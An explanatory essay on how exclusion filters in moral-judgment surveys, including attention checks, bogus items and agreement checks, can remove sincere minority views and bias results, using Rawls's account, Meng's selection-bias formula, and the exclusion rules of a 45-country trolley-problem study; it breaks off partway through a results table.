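# How Filters on Moral Judgment Data Can Remove Minority and Dissenting Views

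## Why moral judgments are filtered before they are used

Psychologists, economists and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) ask large numbers of people for moral judgments, such as whether an act is wrong, how much a consideration matters, or whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. They use the answers to describe what a population values or to decide how a machine should behave. Before analysing the answers, they often discard some of them. A rule that removes respondents or answers at this stage, or gives them less weight, is called a filter. Many filters serve the wider aim of idealization, which means correcting raw moral judgments towards what people would judge if they were attentive, informed, consistent and reflective.

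A filter can remove a person's sincere answers. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, asked adults how relevant fifteen considerations, such as violence or loyalty, were to their thinking about right and wrong. A sixteenth item read "Whether or not someone believed in astrology." They expected attentive people to call this irrelevant, so they excluded the 65 respondents who rated it in the upper half of the scale. In its Catechism, however, the Catholic Church rejects astrology and all other divination as contrary to the honour that people owe to God. A devout Catholic could read the item carefully and rate it highly relevant because she thinks that consulting astrology wrongs God. The rule would exclude her answers to all sixteen items.

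Graham and colleagues had reasons for their rule. They fixed the cutoff in advance, and the 65 people it excluded gave higher and more uniform ratings than other respondents on every group of items, as someone clicking carelessly would. Dropping them did not significantly change the results. But a person who thinks nearly everything bears on right and wrong would produce the same pattern, so nobody could tell the two apart from the ratings alone.

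### Survey answers as evidence

That survey aimed only to describe how liberals and conservatives differ. Other researchers want moral judgments to guide action. Awad and colleagues ran the Moral Machine, an online study that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid a death. They gathered over 40 million data points and identified nine widely shared preferences, including sparing more people rather than fewer and the young rather than the old. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that policymakers should take such data seriously, for two reasons.

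One reason to consult the public's moral judgments is that they can help show what is right. Moral theories rest, directly or indirectly, on intuitions, including intuitions about particular cases. A policymaker who ignores the public's intuitions therefore relies on those of a few philosophers, whose lives may be unusual and whose intuitions also shift with the wording of a case. If people in many cultures share an intuition, and nobody has traced it to a bias, the agreement counts in its favour. The other reason is political, since in a democracy the public's preference for a policy is a reason to adopt it, though other reasons can outweigh it.

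Some philosophers would give the public's answers no weight. Savulescu and colleagues report that John Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless", and that Peter Singer advised forgetting our particular moral judgments because they probably come from discarded religions and the customs of vanished societies. Savulescu and colleagues reply that there is no agreed theory to replace those judgments. For example, theories disagree about whether to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they produce, say it must be diverted. Some deontologists, who hold that certain acts are wrong even when they produce more good, forbid this. A strict egalitarian might flip a coin to give all six people an equal chance.

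Raw answers to moral questions are poor evidence. A respondent may misread the case or answer in haste, and psychologists have found that mood and framing can sway responses to trolley dilemmas. Respondents may also lack relevant knowledge. The public tends to favor rescuing non-disabled people over disabled people, yet most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled. Answers can also reflect prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues argue that a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should have no weight in policy, however many people share it. They point out that some views about women and heretics that are now considered deeply mistaken were once nearly universal.

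Their remedy is to "screen" and so "launder" the data. Researchers should check that answers stay the same when the order and wording of questions change, make sure that participants understand the case, and give them time to reflect. The data should also reflect the whole population, not just a privileged part of it. Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019) had already argued in *From public preferences to ethical policy* that preferences should inform the design of autonomous vehicles only after screening for bias, and only to the degree that they match major ethical theories.

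This proposal combines two operations that are easy to confuse. The first checks whether an answer changes with the wording, which requires no opinion about whether the answer is right. Savulescu and colleagues also expect the laundering stage to exclude intuitions that obviously conflict with all or most reasonable ethical frameworks, and this requires looking at the verdict itself. The philosopher they cite as their starting point was wary of screening by verdict, at least in choosing the judges.

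### Rawls's competent judge

John Rawls, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. He compared ethics with inductive logic, where a logician can look for the rules of good evidence by examining which conclusions sensible people find credible in practice. Rawls proposed to look for principles of justice by examining which moral verdicts sensible people reach. He called a set of principles an explication of those verdicts if a competent person who applied the principles intelligently and consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdict in each case. Such a method can be no better than the verdicts it starts from, so Rawls restricted whose judgments count and which of their judgments count.

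In Rawls's account, a competent moral judge has four characteristics. The judge is intelligent, but "need not be more than normally intelligent". The judge knows the facts of the case and what an average intelligent person knows about the world. The judge is reasonable, which for Rawls means being willing to follow inductive logic in forming beliefs, looking for reasons on both sides, staying open to changing one's mind, and trying to allow for one's own biases. Finally, the judge has sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, either from experience or from imagining what they mean to the people who have them. Judges must not measure the worth of other people's interests by their own preferences.

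Rawls then described considered judgments, the verdicts of competent judges that are fit to serve as data. He set seven conditions:

- The judge is safe from any foreseeable consequence of the verdict.
- The judge stands to gain nothing personally from it.
- The case involves an actual conflict of interests. This rules out hypothetical cases, and Rawls preferred cases that are ordinary and not especially hard.
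- A careful inquiry into the facts comes first, and everyone concerned has a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge feels certain of the verdict.
- The verdict is stable: by and large, competent judges reach it on similar cases at other times and places.
- The verdict is intuitive, in the sense that the judge did not derive it by systematically and consciously applying ethical principles.

Rawls argued that the judgments left after filtering deserve trust because they are more likely than any others to express people's mature convictions, formed under the best conditions available, and because individual quirks tend to cancel out over many judges and cases. These judgments can still be wrong, so he allowed a well-supported principle to overturn some of them if, on reflection, they seem mistaken and the principle does not.

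Few surveys come close to this standard. The third condition alone would exclude every answer in the Moral Machine, since all its crashes are imaginary. The seventh might exclude the Catholic respondent, if she derived her rating of astrology from church teaching. Rawls wanted to use considered judgments to test principles, and a judgment derived from a principle cannot give that principle independent support.

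The same worry about circularity lies behind Rawls's most important restriction. He insisted that whether someone counts as competent cannot depend on the verdicts they reach or the principles they hold. He wanted to be able to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to follow it, and that argument would be circular if accepting the principle were what made someone competent. He also warned that ideologies claim a monopoly of truth and justice for some race, class or institution, and define competence by traits with "no known connection with coming to know". He thought his own criteria describe qualities that people everywhere can have and often do have, at least to some degree. This does not mean that every group has them in equal measure, and when a researcher turns such qualities into a test, a group that fails more often makes up a smaller share of the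 data.

Rawls's rule also protects less than it first appears to. A judge's verdicts may not decide whether the judge is competent, but under the stability condition they help decide which judgments count. In Rawls's own example, a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest cannot decide, so none of their judgments qualifies. That treats all sides alike. But if nine in ten competent judges agree, the majority's verdict seems to qualify, since stability need only hold "by and large", while the tenth judge's verdict is excluded even though that judge is still considered competent. Rawls's reason was that disagreement among competent people undermines confidence that a judgment is correct. This is a fair reason for caution about both sides, but a weaker one for keeping only the majority's verdict. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*,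 complains more broadly that the outcome was more doctrinaire than a method that promised such objectivity should have allowed.

### Four kinds of filter

Survey researchers cannot interview thousands of strangers about their open-mindedness, so they use simpler tests, most of which fall into four kinds.

An attention check is a question whose answer should show whether a respondent is reading, such as "If you read this, check 'completely disagree'" (Rettig and Blom, 2024). Researchers use these checks to catch people who click through a survey without taking in the questions. They also look at how quickly people respond, but Rettig and Blom note that a cutoff between attentive and inattentive respondents has proved hard to set.

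Some attention checks, called bogus items, work only if researchers are right about what attentive people believe. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* describes a bogus item as one that researchers presume every attentive person will answer alike, such as "All my friends are aliens". The astrology question is of this type, and its designers later improved on it. In the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), Graham, Haidt and Nosek ask instead whether being good at math is relevant to right and wrong, and whether it is better to do good than to do bad. An attentive person would find it much harder to fail either question sincerely. Researchers can also allow a single odd answer. In *Transdiagnostic mental health symptom dimensions predict use of flexible model-based inference* (2026), the researchers excluded anyone who failed one direct instruction, but they excluded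 people over items like "I have single-handedly sailed around the world" only if they failed more than one, so someone who had really made that voyage could stay in.

A consistency check tests whether a respondent's answers fit together, or stay the same when a question is repeated. A researcher might ask people to rate "It can never be right to kill a human being", a statement from the same questionnaire, at the start of a survey and again at the end. The repeat is meant to catch answers that reflect a slip or a passing mood. Checks that use opposite statements catch careless respondents who, as Kay (2025) describes, choose the same option many times in a row and so agree with both a statement and its opposite. But it is difficult to decide which statements count as opposites. For example, the questionnaire also includes the statement that a soldier who disagrees with an order should obey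 it out of duty. Someone could accept both this and the ban on killing without contradiction, perhaps because she is thinking of orders that don't involve killing.

A reflection test measures whether a respondent thinks past their first answer, or reasons at a level the test counts as mature. According to *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, the three questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test measure the tendency to give an appealing wrong answer instead of a considered right one. In one question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the respondent must say when it covered half the lake. Many people first think of day 24, but the answer is day 47. Using the test to filter moral judgments assumes that a person who does not check a sum may not examine a moral reaction either. There is also no proof of which moral answer a reflective person would give,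 as there is for the lily pad question.

An agreement check scores respondents by how often they match other respondents or the researchers. Suppose five raters, people who judge items for an AI dataset, must say whether a comment is offensive. Four say no and one says yes. If the rater who said yes is often outvoted, the researchers may drop her or give her answers less weight. They hope to catch people who misunderstood the instructions or are guessing, and they have no answer key to check against. This filter is the furthest from Rawls's rule because it tests the verdict itself. A bogus item about a moral matter comes close to doing the same. The Catholic respondent failed an attention check because she disagreed with the researchers about astrology.

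Each of these filters is a proxy for part of Rawls's account. Attention checks provide evidence about whether the judge took in the case, reflection tests about the judge's intelligence and reasonableness, and the other two filters about the stability of the verdict. None of the four filters measures sympathetic knowledge, so a quick-witted and consistent respondent with no feeling for other people's interests can pass them all.

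### Noise and dissent

The answers that filters target can be either noise or dissent. Noise is answers that do not express the respondent's own judgment, such as random clicks and misreadings, while dissent is sincere judgments that most other people reject. A high rating for astrology looks the same in the data whether it is noise from a man who ticked the same box all the way down the page or dissent from a devout Catholic.

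Curran and Hauser (2019) had people talk through bogus items aloud, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Respondents occasionally gave valid reasons for answers that researchers presume to be invalid, though how often varied considerably by item. If people can have valid reasons for unexpected answers to such items, they can at least as easily have them for unexpected answers to moral questions. The opposite mistake also occurs. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question at random will match the majority about half the time, so checking for agreement with the majority lets some random answers through.

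Prejudice does not fit neatly into either noise or dissent. A prejudiced answer is usually sincere, so it is not noise, and where most people share the prejudice, it is not dissent either. Removing it overrules a judgment on moral grounds. That may be right, but it needs an ethical justification, which evidence of careless answering cannot provide. Hasty answers are more borderline, because after a minute's thought the respondent might withdraw the answer or repeat it.

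### Two senses of "representative"

A sample can be representative in demographics or in views, and neither guarantees the other. It is representative in demographics if its shares of groups such as women, pensioners or Catholics match those of the population. It is representative in views if each moral opinion is about as common in the sample as in the population.

Savulescu and colleagues rely on this distinction when they defend the Moral Machine. Its volunteers were disproportionately men in their twenties and thirties. But just over 490,000 participants gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these factors reversed any of the nine preferences. They conclude that the preferences are probably global. This result supports a claim about the direction of average preferences, but it is weaker evidence of how common minority views are within each group.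 The religious people who chose to take part in an online study about driverless cars may also think differently from those who did not.

A filter can also do the reverse and produce a sample with representative demographics but an unrepresentative mix of views. A researcher who has removed the devout Catholic can recruit other Catholics who pass the astrology item until the Catholic share matches the census again, but no Catholic in the sample will share the judgment for which she was removed.

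## How removing respondents changes a survey's answer

A filter can change a survey's result by shrinking one group relative to the others or by changing which members of a group remain. Suppose, for example, that researchers ask 1,000 people whether they approve of some practice. Of these, 200 belong to a religious minority, and 160 of them (80%) approve. The other 800 belong to the majority, and 160 of them (20%) approve. In total, 320 people (32%) approve. Assume for now that every answer is sincere.

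The researchers then apply a consistency check. In the majority, the pass rate is 90% both for people who approve of the practice and for people who disapprove. In the minority, it is 90% for people who disapprove but only 40% for people who approve. Perhaps the check treats two statements as contradictory even though someone who approves for religious reasons can accept both.

### The share a group keeps

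The filter keeps 64 of the minority's 160 approvers and 36 of its 40 non-approvers, so 100 of its 200 members remain, a pass rate of 50%. The majority keeps 720 of its 800 members. The minority's share of the sample falls from 20% to 12.2% (100 of 820).

The same calculation works for any group. Call its share of the population p, its pass rate a, and the pass rate of everyone else b. The group's survivors make up pa of the original sample and the other survivors make up (1 − p)b, so:

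share after filtering = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Only the ratio of a to b matters. A strict filter that passes 10% of every group leaves the shares unchanged, while a lenient one that passes 99% of the majority and 80% of the minority lowers the minority's share. The losses also compound when researchers use several checks in a row. If the remaining respondents in the earlier example faced a second check, and each group passed it at the same rate as the first, the minority's share would fall to 7.2%.

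### The error in the average

Of the 820 people who remain, 208 approve (64 from the minority and 144 from the majority). Measured approval is therefore 25.4%, 6.6 points below the true figure.

To get a general formula, let Y stand for a person's view (1 for approval, 0 otherwise) and let R be 1 if the filter keeps that person and 0 if it removes them. Multiplying Y by R sets the contribution of everyone removed to zero. The average view among those kept is then the average of RY over the whole sample, divided by the average of R, which is the overall pass rate Pr(R = 1). Subtracting the true average of Y gives the error:

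error = [average of RY − (average of R × average of Y)] / Pr(R = 1) = Cov(R, Y) / Pr(R = 1)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which measures how much passing the filter and approving go together. In the example it is 0.208 − (0.82 × 0.32) = −0.0544, and dividing by 0.82 gives the loss of 6.6 points. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derives this formula for any process that decides who ends up in a dataset. He stresses that the formula is exact, because it only rearranges the definition of the error and assumes nothing about how the sample arose. It does require that the recorded answers can be trusted.

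For a yes-or-no question, the covariance equals the share who approve, times the share who do not, times the gap between their pass rates. Approvers in the example pass at 65% and non-approvers at 90%, so the covariance is again 0.32 × 0.68 × (−0.25) = −0.0544. The overall result therefore moves only if people with different views pass at different rates. Groups can pass at different rates without changing the overall result. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey about regulating AI, about 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check, and the rate varied by country. The results were substantively the same among the 8,631 who passed.

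A larger sample does not help, and it makes the wrong answer look more certain. If the researchers had asked a million people, they would still have measured 25.4%, but their margin of error would have shrunk from about three points to a tenth of a point. Meng imagines pooling polls from the 2016 US presidential election until they cover 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people. If Donald Trump's supporters were 0.1 percentage points less likely to answer than other voters, the pooled result would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400 voters.

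A small gap matters less for a filter that keeps most people, because the formula divides by the share of people kept. A gap of 0.1 points is large when only 1% of people answer, but it would shift the result by at most 0.03 points for a filter that keeps 82%. A filter does serious damage only when people with different views pass at very different rates, as in the example.

### Loss between groups and within them

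The covariance is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is p(1 − p) times the difference in pass rates between the minority and the majority, times the difference in their approval rates, or 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.4) × 0.6 = −0.0384. The within-group part is the average of the covariances inside each group, weighted by group size. The covariance is zero in the majority and 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.08 in the minority. The minority is a fifth of the population, so the within-group part is 0.2 × (−0.08) = −0.016.

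Dividing each part by the overall pass rate of 0.82 converts it to percentage points. The between-group part accounts for about 4.7 of the 6.6 points lost. This loss would have occurred even if the filter had picked its 100 minority members at random. Approval in the minority would have stayed at 80%, but with fewer of its members in the sample, the survey would have measured overall approval at 27.3%.

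The other two points or so come from the within-group part. The filter removed 60% of the minority's approvers and only 10% of its non-approvers, so approval among its remaining members is 64% instead of 80%. A filter can cause this kind of loss without changing any group's share. If 87.5% of the minority's approvers and all of its non-approvers had passed, the minority as a whole would have passed at 90%, the same rate as the majority. A researcher who compared the two pass rates would have found no difference, even though every person removed from the minority approved of the practice.

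### What reweighting restores

A researcher who notices that the minority has shrunk to 12.2% will usually reweight the sample, counting some respondents more than others so that its demographic make-up matches the population's. Each remaining member of the minority then counts as about 1.64 people and each member of the majority as 0.91. This brings the minority back to 20%, but measured approval rises only to 28.8%.

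| | Everyone asked | After the filter | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's share | 20% | 12.2% | 20% |
| Approval in the minority | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| Approval in the majority | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Overall approval | 32% | 25.4% | 28.8% |

Reweighting recovers about half of the loss. It cannot recover the rest because it gives extra weight to the minority members who passed the filter, and they are not typical of the minority. Their approval is 16 points too low, and reweighting magnifies the effect of that error by raising their share of the result from 12.2% to 20%. The error then lowers the overall result by 3.2 points instead of two.

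Reweighting sometimes makes the estimate less accurate. Suppose the filter kept 80% of the minority's approvers and 40% of its non-approvers. The minority's share of the sample would shrink, but its remaining members would approve at a higher rate than the whole group did. These two errors would nearly cancel, giving a filtered estimate of 31.5%. Reweighting would correct only the minority's share, raising the estimate to 33.8%.

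According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), an analysis can avoid selection bias if the chance of being recorded depends only on things the researcher has observed. If the chance also depends on the unobserved answers, adjusting for what was observed is not enough. In the example, reweighting by religion would work if all members of the minority had the same chance of passing, whatever their view. The researcher could try finer categories, such as how often people attend services, and hope that approvers and non-approvers within each category pass equally often. But the answers of the people who passed cannot confirm this because, as Meng points out, everyone in the kept sample has R = 1, so the sample contains no direct information about how R varies with the answer. He adds that uneven weights increase the error unless they weaken the link between selection and answer enough to compensate.

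After reweighting, the published demographic table shows the minority at the correct 20%, so a reader who checks it has no reason to suspect that measured approval in the minority has fallen from 80% to 64%.

Large surveys have had errors of this kind. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, which drew about 75,000 responses per wave. In one wave in March 2021, people with no education beyond high school made up 14% of respondents, compared with 39% of American adults. Weighting raised their share to 39% and brought each racial and ethnic group to within about two points of its true share. Yet by May the survey overstated the share of adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 14 points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by mail from a list of addresses,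 was off by 4.2 points. The people missing from Household Pulse had never answered, rather than being filtered out, but the same formula applies when a researcher removes respondents.

Bradley and colleagues could detect the error because the government keeps its own count of vaccinations. Election results provide the same kind of check. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a 60,000-person survey from the 2024 US presidential election. The organizers had matched respondents to American adults on traits such as gender and race, but the sample still under-represented Trump's voters. After the election, the organizers calculated weights using the actual vote, which reduced the error for Trump to the level of the error for Kamala Harris. These weights worked because they included the result the survey was trying to measure, and researchers studying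 moral judgments have no such result to weight by.

Losing respondents distorts the results of some survey questions much more than others. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) applied a statistical correction to questions from a long-running American election survey, to account for the way a person's chance of responding can depend on what their answer would be. The correction made a substantial difference for a few questions about attitudes and a negligible one for most.

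### When the removed answers are noise

So far, every answer in the example has been sincere. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 respondents, spread evenly over both groups, clicked "approve" or "disapprove" at random, and that their real views match those of everyone else in their group. About half of the random clicks would be "approve", so unfiltered approval would be about 33.8% instead of 32%. A filter that removed exactly those 100 people would bring the estimate back to 32%. Random clicks distort estimates of rare views much more. If only 2% of people held a view, the same clicks would raise the estimate to about 6.8%.

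Filtering is harder to judge when careless answers favor one option. In the original example, the filter removed 100 members of the minority, of whom 96 had approved. Unlike a pollster whose calls go unanswered, the researcher still has these answers, but counting them doesn't show whether they reflect carelessness or dissent. If the 96 people answered carelessly and their real views resemble those of the minority members who passed, true approval is 64% in the minority and 28.8% overall. The unfiltered figure of 32% is then wrong, and filtering followed by reweighting gives exactly the right answer. More generally, Li (2022) writes in *Three Essays on Survey Methods and Their Applications* that dropping inattentive people and reweighting works if, had they paid attention, they would have answered much like attentive people with similar characteristics.

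Real filters remove a mixture of noise and sincere answers. In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) discuss a survey experiment in which 69% to 81% of respondents passed each of four attention checks. The correlation between any two checks was only 0.41 to 0.47, although perfect measures of the same attentiveness would have agreed. Some inattentive people pass by luck, and some attentive people fail by mistake. Nakamura and Imai conclude that people who pass need not be representative of attentive people, and that the resulting bias can be large and go in either direction.

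One proposed method estimates treatment effects among attentive people from three or more imperfect attention checks. It assumes that errors on different checks are unrelated among people with the same attentiveness and measured background traits. This is plausible for accidental errors, but less so when a believer's faith leads her to give the "wrong" answer to several checks, unless the researchers have measured her faith.

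Li and R. Michael Alvarez tested filtering by comparing survey answers with official records. They surveyed registered voters in Orange County, California, after the November 2018 election and linked 6,952 completed responses to records of who had voted and how. One attention check told respondents to select a given option in a grid, and 15% failed it. 45% failed another, which was hidden in a question about news websites. People who failed were less accurate. For example, 18.4% of those who failed the grid check misreported whether they had voted in the June 2018 primary, compared with 12.9% of those who passed. Most people who failed still gave correct answers, and a filter would have discarded them.

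With either check, dropping the people who failed slightly increased the error in estimated turnout in five of the six elections that Li and Alvarez examined. In November 2018, the full sample overstated turnout by 2.1 points, while the people who passed the stricter check overstated it by 3.0. The filter removed some false claims of having voted, but it also removed actual non-voters, who failed the checks more often. According to the records, turnout in the June primary was 64% among those who failed the grid check and 72% among those who passed.

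The same filters reduced the error in estimates of voting by mail in five of the six elections. People who failed the checks were about as likely as others to have voted by mail, so removing them removed mistaken reports without skewing the sample. In November 2018, the stricter check reduced the error from 5.5 points to 4.4. The same respondents had failed the same checks in both analyses, and only a comparison with the records could show that filtering had helped with one question and not the other.

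## The trolley problem in 45 countries

Researchers have no official records of moral judgments to check a filter against, but they can analyse the same answers with and without the filter and compare the results. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) did this in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, using answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries. Their main analysis left out about four in five of them.

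### Force and intention

The study repeated experiments that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2009. In each version of the trolley problem, a bystander called Joe can save five workmen only by doing something that kills one. Greene and colleagues found that people judge the act less acceptable when Joe both uses personal force, meaning his own physical effort, and intends the harm. Joe intends the harm if the man's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect.

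Study 1 tested force alone. Some participants read that Joe uses a pole to push a workman off a footbridge, and others read that he hits a switch that opens a trap door under the workman. In both versions the man's body stops the trolley. Study 2 varied force and intention separately, using four versions:

- **Standard switch** (neither): Joe diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one workman.
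- **Loop** (intention only): the side track leads back to the main track, so the five survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops.
- **Obstacle collide** (force only): Joe runs across a footbridge to reach a switch and knocks a workman off on the way.
- **Standard footbridge** (both): Joe pushes a workman off the bridge into the trolley's path.

Each participant read one trolley version and rated Joe's act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). They then rated a matching story about a speedboat, whose driver can reach five drowning swimmers in time only by doing something that drowns his passenger.

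Bago and colleagues wanted to know whether the American findings held elsewhere, so they analysed three clusters of countries separately. They took the clusters from the Moral Machine researchers, who had grouped countries by their moral preferences. The cluster names are only loosely geographical. The Eastern cluster includes China, India, Iran and North Macedonia, the Southern cluster includes Turkey, Hungary and Mexico, and the Western cluster includes the United States, Brazil and Singapore.

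### The exclusion rules

Bago and colleagues registered their exclusion rules before collecting the data. One rule excluded anyone who reported a technical problem. Another excluded anyone whose native language differed from the survey's, because earlier research had found that people judge dilemmas differently in a second language.

The survey ended with three bogus items to catch careless respondents: "I was born on February 30th", "I've travelled to the Moon three times" and "I can read and write". Anyone who got one wrong was excluded. These items carry much less risk than the astrology question, since it is hard to imagine a sincere moral or religious reason for getting them wrong.

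The confusion rule relied on participants' own reports. They could say that the material had not confused them, that it had confused them only at first, or that they were "still somewhat confused" and did not think they had understood it well enough to give reasonable answers. Bago and colleagues excluded the people who chose the last option. Confused participants plausibly give noisier answers, but the rule catches only those who notice and admit their confusion, so someone who confidently misread the story would stay in the sample.

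Unlike the filters described so far, the familiarity rule was meant to exclude people who might answer differently because they already knew the trolley problem from a class or from popular culture. Near the end of the survey, Bago and colleagues asked participants, "Before this experiment, were you familiar with moral dilemmas of this kind". Participants answered on a scale from 1 (absolutely not) to 5 (absolutely), and everyone who chose 4 or 5 was excluded. For the same reason, the researchers asked the participating laboratories not to recruit philosophers or philosophy students.

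Excluding participants who already know the trolley problem is nearly the reverse of a reflection test, since it removes many people who have already thought about such cases. Rawls's exclusion of judgments derived from a principle partly supports it, because a student who learned about the problem in a lecture on utilitarianism may simply apply the theory. Still, participants who know the problem usually give their own judgment. Excluding them makes sense for a study of untutored reactions, but not for a study of what a population thinks.

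### Attention, memory or reading

The last rule was an attention check. After rating both stories, participants answered the question "Which description below most accurately describes the first dilemma that you saw?" They were told to read all six options very carefully. Each option described one of the project's six trolley versions, and each participant had seen only one of them.

The supplement to *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* gives the full wording, and some of the options closely resemble each other. In three of them, Joe makes a workman with a heavy backpack fall from a bridge, using his bare hands, a pole or a trap door. In the other three, he redirects the trolley with a switch. The options for the standard switch and the loop differ mainly in whether the five men would have lived if the side track had been empty. Readers of the loop story learn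 that the men would have died. The standard switch story doesn't mention an empty side track, so even an attentive participant would still have to work out the answer.

To pass the check, a participant therefore had to understand the story, remember it while explaining her judgment and reading about the speedboat, and then compare six long sentences. Bago and colleagues acknowledge that their strict checks may have disproportionately excluded people with less working memory or weaker reading comprehension.

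Results from a second check suggest that reading load mattered. Participants also had to identify the speedboat story, which they had read more recently. If fading memory had been the main problem, they should have done better on this question, but they did worse. About 41% failed it, compared with 37% for the trolley question, as calculated from the published counts. The speedboat story came without the sketch that accompanied the trolley story, and its options were hard to tell apart. In two of them, the driver accelerates and the passenger falls off, and they differ mainly in whether he accelerates to lighten the boat.

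Someone who answered the three bogus items at random would get at least one wrong seven times in eight. Someone who gave the same answer to all three would always fail, because the correct answers are no, no and yes. Only 494 people failed these items, while about 10,000 failed the trolley attention check, so random clicking can explain only a small part of the trolley failures. Skimming may explain more, since a person can skip through a long story and still read a one-line statement about the moon. Some people who had not read the story will also have passed the trolley check, because one guess in six is right.

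Bago and colleagues had a good reason to be strict. They were testing whether force and intention affect moral judgment, and a participant who cannot tell the loop case from the standard switch case may never have noticed the difference they were testing. The same rule would be much harder to defend in a survey of whether people accept killing one person to save five, because a participant who has forgotten how the tracks joined up may still have made that judgment.

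The check may be flawed even for its original purpose, because it tests memory of the details whose moral importance the study was measuring. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong has little reason to remember whether Joe used a pole or a trap door. If such people failed more often, the check removed sincere participants to whom the details made no difference, and the details would seem to matter more than they do in the population. The published analyses do not test whether this happened.

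### How many people each rule removed

Bago and colleagues report how many people in each cluster met each criterion for exclusion. Their attention check percentages are easy to misread because they divide the failures in each study by the number of participants in both. For example, 2,974 people failed the trolley check in Study 1, which is listed as 10.8% of all participants but is about 38% of the 7,744 people in that study. The two studies had separate participants, so adding their failures gives a valid failure rate for each cluster.

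| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,877 | 5,333 | 18,292 |
| Still confused | 19.4% | 12.3% | 9.4% |
| Careless responding | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Technical problem | 13.7% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Non-native speaker | 9.0% | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Familiar with such dilemmas | 43.0% | 46.9% | 56.5% |
| Failed trolley attention check (calculated) | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| Kept for the trolley analysis (calculated) | 18% | 25% | 19% |

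The percentages in a column add up to more than the total loss because many people broke several rules. The last two rows come from adding the published counts for the two studies and do not appear in the paper.

Some of the paper's totals do not match its counts. It reports 7,744 and 19,340 participants in its two studies, which add up to 418 fewer than its total of 27,502. It puts overall exclusions at 80.6%, while its sample sizes imply 79.8% for the trolley stories and 82.0% for the speedboat stories. These gaps are small, but there is a larger one in the analysis that keeps people already familiar with the dilemmas. The paper gives an exclusion rate of 36.2% for that analysis, but its sample sizes for the trolley stories add up to 13,368 people, which means the other rules excluded 51.4%.

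The attention and confusion rules affected the Eastern cluster most. Its participants were twice as likely as Western ones to say they were still confused, and 47% of them failed the attention check, compared with 34% in the West. Bago and colleagues suggest that participants outside the West may have struggled with some of the speedboat stories, which Greene and colleagues had written for Americans. Teams in each country translated the material, had others translate it back, and tested it on fluent readers, but an accurately translated story can still be harder to follow in some places than in others.

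The familiarity rule had the opposite effect. More than half of Western participants already knew this kind of dilemma, compared with 43% of Eastern ones. If these had been the only two rules, and failing one had not changed a person's chance of failing the other, the attention check would have kept 53% of the Eastern cluster and the familiarity rule 57% of those, leaving 30%. The same calculation gives 33% for the South and 29% for the West, so the two rules together would have kept a similar share of each cluster, even though the shares kept by each rule alone differed widely.

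The make-up of the sample barely changed, because a group's share after filtering depends on the ratio of pass rates. The Eastern cluster made up 14.1% of all participants and 12.7% of those kept for the trolley analysis. These shares affect any average that pools the clusters, since moral preferences can differ between them. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found the same broad pattern of preferences everywhere, but its strength varied by country. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that people in the Eastern countries it studied were significantly less willing to accept a sacrifice than people in the Western ones. If Bago and colleagues had used only the attention and confusion rules, a pooled average would have tilted towards the Western view.

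But in the East, the filter mostly removed people who had trouble with the material or did not read it closely, while in the West it mostly removed people who already knew the trolley problem. The published counts suggest that about 54% of people who knew the problem met the other requirements, compared with 43% of those who did not. Some of that gap may arise because Western participants were both more likely to know the problem and more likely to meet the other requirements. The familiarity rule alone removed 7,815 people who had met every other requirement, more than the 5,553 who remained.

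### How the rules changed the findings

The main finding of Study 1 did not depend on the filters. In all three clusters, people judged Joe's act less acceptable when he used a pole than when he used a switch. With every filter applied, the difference on the nine-point scale was 0.85 points in the East, 1.10 in the South and 0.59 in the West. The evidence was strong in every cluster, and remained so when Bago and colleagues put back first the familiar participants and then everyone.

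The results of Study 2 were more sensitive. Bago and colleagues tested whether force matters more when Joe also intends the harm, which would be an interaction between force and intention. They measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the interaction exists than if it does not. They counted a Bayes factor above 10 as strong evidence for the interaction, one below one tenth as strong evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive.

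The table shows the size of the interaction for the trolley stories, which is how many more points force lowered the rating when the harm was intended than when it was not. Bayes factors are in brackets. The last column covers only the people the familiarity rule removed, and its data come from the supplement to *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*.

| | All rules | Familiar people put back | Familiar people only |
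|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | −0.11 (0.59) | 0.85 (2.85) | 2.00 (57) |
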